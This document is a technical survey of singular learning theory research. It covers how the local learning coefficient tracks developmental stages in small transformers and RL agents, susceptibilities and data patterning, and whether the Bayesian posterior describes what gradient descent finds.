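Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the local learning coefficient plateaus. The idea comes from Bayesian inference, where the posterior can switch abruptly between solutions as the amount of data grows. They treat the connection only as an analogy, because gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference.

Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are noisy, so the researchers first fit a smooth curve to them. They then calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step and mark the points where the slope is zero. If the LLC rises, levels off and rises again, the slope may never reach zero. In that case, they mark the point where the slope is smallest as the curve levels off, provided the slope there is below a chosen tolerance.

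The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance. For example, the language model's local learning coefficient rises 75 times as fast per step in the second stage as in the last, but only seven times as fast per unit of log time. If the tolerance is set on the slope per step, most of late training could count as one long plateau. Once these choices are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement.

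### Five stages in a language model

The language model has about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, with no MLPs.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Induction circuit, first part |
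| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction circuit, second part |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |

Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text, which measure how often each token follows another. The predictions' cross-entropy against those frequencies was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value.

In the second stage, the model learned n-grams, which are longer runs of tokens, such as the pieces of the word "Linux". It also began to use the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. Removing this embedding had almost no effect on the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

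The induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in a text, formed in the next two stages. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token, and two second-layer heads then learned to find earlier occurrences of the current token. The model's use of earlier text improved during the fourth stage. Preparation for the circuit had begun in the second stage, when its future heads started to write to and read from a shared part of the model's internal signal. Neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit yet.

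Olsson and colleagues had found a similar progression when they compared trained models of different depths. Models with no attention layers learn bigrams, and one-layer models learn patterns of three tokens that need not be adjacent. The two-layer model went through similar strategies within a single training run.

### Five stages in a regression model

The second transformer has about 50,000 parameters and learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence has its own hidden list of weights, and each example pairs some numbers with their weighted sum plus a little noise. The model has to predict the next sum. With one number per example and no noise, if the sequence pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, the model should answer 12 for 4.

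| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero for every input |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None identified |

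Zero is the best prediction for a model that ignores the examples, because the hidden weights average zero. Most of the drop in the loss happened in the second stage.

During the third and fourth stages, the test loss kept falling, but the model got worse at learning from examples with much larger numbers than usual. The test loss didn't reflect this because it covers only typical sequences. Many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the model's internal signals before the output, also shrank to zero. The model's output then depended on only a few dimensions of those signals.

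### The loss, the Hessian and other seeds

The regression model's loss curve clearly shows the ends of the first two stages but not the later boundaries. The language model's loss curve shows the boundaries less clearly. That model's local learning coefficient (LLC) fell shortly before the bump in the loss curve that accompanies the formation of induction heads.

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the regression model's Hessian. These measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. Both rose with the LLC early in the second stage, then began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. Around step 120,000 they started to rise again while the LLC was falling. The LLC estimates therefore contained information that these two measures did not, at least in this model. In Pythia-1B, by contrast, Ji and colleagues found that LLC estimates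 ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds to see how much the stages depend on chance. All five regression models had the same five stages. All five language models had the same first four stages, but in three of them the last stage split further. The estimates late in training are noisy, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra boundaries.

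The estimates can agree between seeds without measuring the true LLC. Each estimate is the samples' average rise in loss above the checkpoint's, multiplied by a factor nβ, which is about 22 for the language model under the rule Hoogland and colleagues give. The estimated LLC grew by about 58 over the run, so the average rise in loss grew by about 2.7, while training lowered the test loss by only 4.5 in total. Near the end, the samples were therefore much worse models than the checkpoint, and the estimates describe a wide region around it.

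### Coincidence and cause

The 2024 preprint of this work was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), replaces "Drives" with "and". Hoogland and colleagues now call their findings suggestive evidence of a link between degeneracy and development, and leave establishing a causal relationship to future work.

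The new title fits the evidence better. A head that starts to use its weights makes the loss more sensitive to them, which can raise the LLC, so the change in structure may cause the change in degeneracy. The training data could also cause both. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the degeneracy directly and see whether the new structure forms earlier or later.

Some boundaries also match the other measurements only loosely. The first-layer heads' attention to the previous token rises through both the third and the fourth stage of the language model, so it doesn't mark the boundary between them. In the regression model, some normalisation weights begin to shrink halfway through the second stage. Because there are several measures of behaviour and structure, a few are likely to change near any boundary. The bigram result is stronger because it concerns a specific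 turning point close to step 900.

A one-layer language model's predictions also came closest to bigram frequencies at step 900, but step 900 was the second boundary in its LLC curve instead of the first. The LLC had fallen between steps 400 and 900, for reasons that Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate closely. The same change in behaviour can therefore follow a rise in the LLC in one model and a fall in another.

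Hoogland and colleagues describe the two models as case studies and do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages. They expect only large changes, such as learning to use earlier text, to produce separate plateaus. Smaller changes may not visibly affect the LLC of the whole model. Researchers can use the LLC to detect a change without knowing the model's algorithm, but they still have to work out what the change means.

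### Coefficients for single attention heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates the LLC for one attention head at a time, in the same kind of two-layer model, to find where changes happen. The sampler moves only that head's weights and keeps the others fixed, which gives a weight-refined LLC. A data-refined LLC instead measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. The two refinements can be combined.

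In a network with output a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, changing a₂ has no effect on data where x₂ is always zero, so the refined coefficient of a₂ is 0. On data where x₂ varies, it is ½. The coefficients of separate parts don't generally add up to the coefficient of the whole network. In the two-parameter network y = abx, each weight on its own has a coefficient of ½ at any solution, and so does the whole network.

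The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched what the heads did at the end of training. Some heads attended to the previous or the current token, and others performed induction. The remaining heads mostly helped predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them.

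In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams had higher coefficients, while heads that followed a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. This is some evidence that the LLC tracks simplicity in real networks, a question Lau and colleagues had left open.

The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by disabling each head and finding the tokens where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. The test is convincing because it doesn't rely on the coefficient, though it covers only one pair of heads.

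In theory, a₂ in the earlier example has a coefficient of ½ even if x₂ is nonzero in only one data point in a million. Real estimates come from samples at a finite distance, so they also depend on how often and how strongly a weight matters. A higher estimate on code may therefore mean that the head affects the loss on code more strongly, rather than that more of its weights matter.

Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can predict. Early in training, these coefficients resembled those on ordinary text, but from about the third stage they fell relative to the ordinary-text coefficients in every head. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was replacing some of what it had learned about simple multigrams, and used it to find a circuit in which heads in both layers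 together predict more complex multigrams. This replacement might also help explain why the whole model's LLC falls in that stage, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Susceptibilities

A data-refined LLC compares one dataset with another. A susceptibility instead measures the effect of a very small change in the data. One chooses a quantity tied to a component of the model, such as the rise in loss when only that component's weights move, and averages it over the posterior near a checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as one kind of data becomes more common:

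χ = d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is the chosen quantity, h is the size of the change in the data, and ΔL is the resulting change in the loss per unit of h. The covariance is over the original posterior, so samples from it are enough to estimate the susceptibility without retraining.

Suppose the network a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ has the target x₁, and its inputs are uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1. When only a₁ moves, the rise in loss is ½(a₁ − 1)². If φ is nβ times this rise and the sampler has no pull towards the checkpoint, the average of φ is ½. Increasing the average square of x₁ by a small fraction h narrows the posterior over a₁, and the average of φ becomes ½/(1 + h), or about ½ − ½h, so the susceptibility is −½. Increasing the average square of x₂ doesn't affect a₁, so the susceptibility to this change is zero.

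In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues followed a small language model through training using susceptibilities, which measure how each part of the model responds to slightly more data of a given kind. They calculated these for many tokens in their contexts, then mapped the tokens with UMAP, which tries to keep items with similar lists of numbers close together. During training, the map developed a recognisable layout, which they compare to the body plan of an embryo. The map showed the induction circuit forming and a group of space tokens that led them to a previously unknown mechanism for counting spaces.

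The general layout was similar across four random seeds. UMAP can distort distances and gap sizes, so the shape of one map is weak evidence about a model's structure. Finding a similar layout in separately trained models is better evidence, though they all had the same architecture and training data.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

A model can also stop using a general solution after learning it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained transformers on a limited set of regression tasks, each defined by a hidden list of weights. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models at first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the weights small. They later specialised in the tasks from their training data.

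Suppose every training task multiplies the input by either 1 or 3. If a new task multiplies it by 2.4, ridge regression finds roughly the right number after a few examples. A fully specialised model uses 3, the closer of the two training values. Specialising lowers the loss on the training tasks but makes the model worse on new ones.

Carroll and colleagues attribute the switch to a tradeoff between loss and complexity that changes during training. Ridge regression is the simpler solution, while the specialised one is more accurate on the training tasks. Their LLC measurements supported this explanation. The switch resembles the one between two solutions in the free energy formula, with training time in place of the amount of data.

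### Opposing staircases in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. The formula then favours simple strategies with high regret when there is little data, and complex strategies with low regret when there is a lot. Elliott and colleagues predicted that regret would drop suddenly during training as the LLC suddenly rose.

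The test used a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The reward is smaller if the mouse takes longer. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and equally likely to be on any square in the rest. The table gives average local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates for 25 training runs.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average LLC | Standard deviation |
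|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The first strategy always reaches the corner but wastes moves by bumping into walls. From the square diagonally next to the corner, for example, it takes three moves on average instead of two. Training stayed in each phase for a long time and moved between phases quickly. On a graph, regret falls in steps while the LLC rises in steps, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases.

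The second phase does not always occur. Elliott and colleagues varied how often the cheese was in the corner and how much a delay reduced the reward. When delays reduced the reward only slightly, some agents stayed in the first phase longer and others went directly to the third. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for the 25 runs because those settings produced two transitions most often, so the table shows what happens when all three phases occur but not how often that happens.

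The results match the prediction, but other theories could also explain them. The first strategy ignores what the mouse sees, so many of the network's weights hardly affect its behaviour. The third depends on the positions of both the mouse and the cheese. Any measure of how strongly the weights affect behaviour would probably rise from the first strategy to the third, and saddle-to-saddle theories also predict growing complexity. The mathematical proof covers only environments without random transitions, and for strategies that are not optimal it needs an extra condition that one has to check separately.

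The experiment also shows how stopping training early can leave an agent with the wrong goal. A mouse in the second phase behaves perfectly whenever the cheese is in the corner, but it may walk past cheese elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the preference for simpler solutions could keep an agent using such a strategy, even if a better one is available.

### When the coefficient falls

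In every run, the LLC estimate gradually fell during the third phase, while the mouse's strategy and regret hardly changed. Something inside the network was still changing after its performance had levelled off. In the two transformers, by contrast, the loss was still improving slowly when the LLC estimate fell.

Saddle-to-saddle theories do not explain these falls. The free energy formula partly explains them, since the more degenerate of two solutions with the same loss has lower free energy. But as Hoogland and colleagues point out, an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the less degenerate solution in the first place.

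In a small network with output b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) and a target of zero, the LLC can fall without any change in the output. The LLC is 1 at (a₁, a₂, b) = (0, 0, 1) and ½ at (1, 0, 0), and lowering b to zero and then raising a₁ to 1 leads from the first point to the second at zero loss. The gradient is zero along this path, so plain gradient descent starting at the first point would never move. Noise, weight decay or some other feature of the training method would have to push the weights along the path.

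The shrinking normalisation weights in the regression model may work in a similar way. Once such a weight reaches zero, some weights in the next layer no longer affect the output, which makes the solution more degenerate. Training used no weight decay or dropout, so the usual forms of regularisation did not cause the shrinkage.

However, this argument holds only if the weights reach exactly zero. Suppose that, in the small network, b is fixed and the sampler moves only a₁ and a₂, starting from zero. Their true refined coefficient is 1 for any nonzero b. With nβ = 1,000 and a pull of γ = 100, the estimate is 0.91 for b = 1 but only 0.09 for b = 0.1. The estimate can therefore fall when weights shrink without reaching zero. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the collapse may not explain all of the fall in the LLC, and they describe a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

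## Whether the Bayesian theory describes gradient descent

The learning coefficient comes from a theory of Bayesian inference, but people train large networks by gradient descent. Using the coefficient to predict the result of training therefore takes an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The posterior concentrates where the free energy is low. Among solutions of equal loss, this means a low learning coefficient.
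2. Gradient descent ends up where the posterior concentrates, or at least goes through the same transitions.
3. So the learning coefficient helps predict which solution training finds.

Watanabe proved the premise about the posterior, under conditions that real networks may not meet. No comparable theorem covers the premise about gradient descent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

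### SGD as a sampler

SGD resembles Langevin dynamics, which moves the parameters downhill while adding random noise. If Langevin dynamics runs for long enough at the right temperature, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior mass. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would do the same if the noise in its gradients were constant and equally strong in all directions.

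If each example's gradient had a variance of 1 in every direction, SGD with batch size B and a small learning rate η would settle into a density proportional to exp(−(2B/η)L(w)). The posterior for n examples is roughly proportional to exp(−nL(w)), so the two match if η = 2B/n. For 50,000 examples and batches of 100, η would be 0.004. With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD's density would instead match the posterior for only 2,000 examples.

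Real gradient noise varies in size and is stronger in some directions than others. In the two-parameter network, every example's gradient is zero at every solution, so SGD stops at the first solution it reaches, while Langevin dynamics would wander along the curve ab = 1. If the targets contain random errors, some noise remains at the solutions, but it pushes the weights only across the valley.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analysed SGD with a constant learning rate. SGD first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and with suitable settings the distribution of the points it visits approximates the posterior. But this result describes movement around one optimum, whereas the learning coefficient is supposed to help predict which of several optima training reaches.

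Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly tested which solutions training finds. They repeatedly trained standard networks to zero training error and estimated how often training arrived at each function. They then compared this frequency with the function's posterior probability, given zero training error. The two correlated well, and SGD mostly found the few functions with high posterior probability. They conclude that SGD is not the main source of a network's preference for simple functions, although trained networks still differ from the Bayesian prediction in smaller ways.

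This is good evidence that SGD favours functions with high posterior probability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning coefficient. Given zero training error, a function's posterior probability is proportional to the prior volume of the parameters that produce it. That volume depends on the learning coefficient and also on constant factors that the coefficient doesn't include.

### What the posterior does not depend on

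Wang and Murfet list three things that determine the posterior: the architecture, the data distribution and the prior. Weight decay fits because it acts like a prior that favours small weights. The starting weights, learning rate and optimiser don't fit, yet all three affect training. In the two-parameter network, the starting point determines which solution training reaches when the steps are tiny, and larger steps can lead to flatter solutions. Simplified Muon changes the order in which a linear network learns, and switching from SGD to Adam can put two copies of a network in separate basins.

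So gradient descent can't match the posterior exactly, but it could still share the posterior's broader tendencies, such as favouring solutions with lower learning coefficients at equal loss. All solutions of the two-parameter network have the same learning coefficient, so the influence of the starting point there doesn't contradict any prediction based on the coefficient. An optimiser that consistently reached the solution with the higher coefficient, at equal loss and with plenty of data, would be a counterexample.

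### Transitions over data and over time

A weaker version of the premise concerns transitions instead of end points. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In one set of experiments, it had to compress six features into two dimensions. During training, the network jumped between different arrangements of the features.

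They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which Elliott and colleagues summarise. If training jumps from one region of parameter space to another, the posterior should also switch between those regions at some dataset size. Ignoring smaller terms, the switch happens at the n for which

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

where ΔL is the fall in loss and Δλ is the rise in the learning coefficient. If the first jump lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 1, the switch comes at about 650 examples. If the next lowers the loss by 0.001 and again raises λ by 1, it comes at about 9,100. The two orders agree because the later jump gains less loss for each unit of λ. With the jumps reversed, the posterior would skip the middle region altogether.

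In the six-feature experiments, every observed jump lowered the loss and raised the coefficient, so the formula gives a dataset size for each. Chen, Lau and colleagues are more confident about switches at large n, where the free energy formula is more reliable and small errors in λ matter less.

However, almost any jump to a lower loss and a higher coefficient passes this test. Jumps where both fall are more informative, because the posterior should then put more weight on the later region at every dataset size, unless the ignored constants change this. The two transformers that Hoogland and colleagues trained had stages in which the loss and the estimated coefficient both fell. The hypothesis doesn't explain those stages, unless the estimates are misleading.

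It is also unclear why training time should play the role of dataset size. Elliott and colleagues partly answer this for reinforcement learning. Their agent collects new experience at every step, so after S steps with batches of B episodes, it has learned from B × S episodes.

### Grokking as a move between basins

In Cullen and colleagues' account of grokking, the learning coefficient determines whether a basin that memorises the training data or one that generalises is statistically preferable. The optimiser determines when, and whether, training moves from one to the other. The account therefore doesn't equate training time with the amount of data.

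They trained networks with one hidden layer and squared activations on addition modulo 53, with 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. The networks fitted the training data quickly. The estimated coefficient then rose to a peak and fell, while training accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The estimate therefore revealed a change that training accuracy did not, even though it used only training data.

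The trace of the Hessian followed a similar course until grokking ended. It then began to rise while the estimated coefficient kept falling, so the estimate reflected more than curvature. The estimate's absolute size means little, because estimates for the same model varied by orders of magnitude when Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's settings.

Taken at face value, their formulas imply that the coefficient should rise, not fall, as the network moves from memorising to generalising. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, they give the memorising solution a coefficient between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, which is about 2,800 to 27,100 here. Their general formula for such networks gives 79 for each unit of a typical generalising solution, or about 80,900 in total.

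The formulas are hard to compare because the one for memorising lets only the output weights vary, while the one for generalising lets all of them vary. Cullen and colleagues also note that a generalising solution has a lower coefficient if it effectively uses fewer units. Its coefficient would be below 27,100 only if it used at most 343 of the 1,024 units. So far, the fall has been measured but not derived.

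Grokking also counts against the premise that gradient descent samples from the posterior, at least if the premise is read strictly. If the posterior strongly favours the generalising basin, a sampler would almost never be in the memorising one, yet these networks spent a long time there. The posterior might predict where training ends, but not how long it takes to get there. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the full connection between the posterior and SGD remains open.

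### Steering training through the data

If training follows the posterior, changing the data so that the posterior shifts should change what training finds. Wang and Murfet tested this with a method they call patterning. They start from the equation

dμ = χ dh

where μ is a list of measurements of a model's internal structure, h describes the mix of training data, and χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. To produce a chosen change in μ, they solve the equation for the smallest suitable dh. If one measurement rises by 2 for each unit of data A and another by 0.5 for each unit of data B, raising both by 1 takes half a unit of A and two units of B.

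In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit in the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Each token had 16 susceptibilities, one per attention head. One combination of these picked out tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting.

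With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and work more strongly. Models with normal weighting typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Suppressing the circuit also had side effects, such as changing the susceptibilities for parts of words and numbers.

The result confirms the prediction, but almost any theory of learning would predict the same thing. A model is unlikely to learn to continue patterns if training doesn't reward it for doing so. Wang and Murfet also chose some changes to the data by hand, without using susceptibilities. Collapsing long runs of spaces broke up a group of space tokens on their map of the model, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a new group. Changes to the data can therefore shape structure predictably even when nobody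 uses the posterior to choose them.

The bracket task is a better test, because the counting and nesting rules have equal training loss and the posterior's choice should depend on their learning coefficients. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models to find strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They found two useful types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. More of these should make nesting more complex and so favour counting.
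- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and spend most of their length with more closing than opening brackets. More of these should make counting more complex and so favour nesting.

Both rules classify all these strings as false, so the added examples don't directly indicate which rule is right. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new models on each dataset, combining ten seeds with ten orderings of the data. Accuracy in the table measures how often the models match the nesting rule on held-out strings that the two rules classify differently.

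| Training data | Mean held-out accuracy | Effect on the learning coefficients of existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, much more for nesting |

With extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count, and the coefficients changed as planned. The "almost equal" strings also moved the models in the intended direction, but did not raise the coefficient for counting as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that their change to the data was too large for a method that assumes tiny changes. The gap between the two coefficients still shifted in favour of nesting, so the outcome agrees with the theory.

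This is the best evidence here that the coefficient can help predict how training turns out, though the added strings may instead have made one rule faster to learn. The results for the original data also don't look like samples from a posterior. With plenty of data, even a difference of 1 between the coefficients should give one rule nearly all the posterior mass, but the trained models split between the rules. Either the two free energies are almost equal, or training follows the posterior only loosely.

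### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain generalisation in neural networks. The objection would stand even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior, because it concerns which functions the posterior gives most weight. Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that can represent polynomials of degree four. The model satisfies the theory's assumptions, but those assumptions alone don't bias it towards functions that people would consider simple.

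If each parameter is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a polynomial coefficient that is a single parameter has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of zero, while one that is the product of five parameters has a 51% chance. When the data don't determine the coefficient, a Bayesian learner therefore tends to drop whichever term has five parameters, whether that is x or x⁴. Its predictions are good only if this preference suits the task. Watanabe's result that the excess loss falls like λ/n applies whichever term has the five parameters, but only once there is enough data to determine the coefficient.

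A commenter on Skalse's post replied that it wasn't obvious which function in the example had the lower learning coefficient. The calculation above supports that doubt. If the true value of the polynomial's coefficient is zero, λ for that term is ½ in both designs, and only the multiplicity differs. So the main term of the free energy formula doesn't explain the preference.

Another reply, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, accepts that the theory does not yet provide everything people want from it, for example about generalisation from limited data. Foré argues that Skalse's own alternative also studies singular models and so counts as part of the theory. Researchers could, for instance, look for bounds that connect it to the learning coefficient. This argument defends the field more than it defends the claim that the coefficient predicts what training finds.

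*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a related problem. The free energy formula becomes exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, but in models with many parameters its errors may be enormous at realistic dataset sizes. Suppose a million directions each have a curvature of 0.000001, with a standard normal prior. The true λ is 500,000, so with 10,000 examples the term λ log n is about 4.6 million. The directions contribute only about 5,000 to the free energy, because 10,000 examples are too few to detect such slight curvature. The terms that the formula treats as constant make up the difference.

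### Levine's "Opposing staircases" problem

Levine proposes that mathematicians first connect the Bayesian theory to gradient descent in deep linear networks, where they can calculate both. In these networks the loss falls in steps, with each plateau near a saddle point. The problem is to find a measure of complexity for the plateaus, and to prove or refute that complexity rises as the loss falls.

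The local learning coefficient can't be used unchanged at a saddle, because a saddle isn't a local minimum. The parameters with a lower loss than the saddle's fill a volume that doesn't shrink to zero. As a first check, Levine suggests running the usual estimator along a simulated staircase anyway. At the origin of the two-parameter network, with nβ = 1,000 and a weak pull, the samples would move to the solutions, where the loss is ½ lower, and the estimate would be about −500.

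Levine also suggests a candidate for a better measure, based on the nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The measure is the exponent at which their volume shrinks as ε shrinks. Near the origin of the two-parameter network, the loss is about ½ − ab, so these are the parameters with ab between −ε and ε. Their area shrinks like ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the solutions the exponent is ½, so this measure falls as the network learns.

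The candidate doesn't rise between plateaus either. At any strict saddle where the loss also curves upward in some direction, the parameters with the same loss as the saddle form a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's form a thin layer around that surface, so the exponent is again 1. Finding opposing staircases in these networks would therefore require a different measure.
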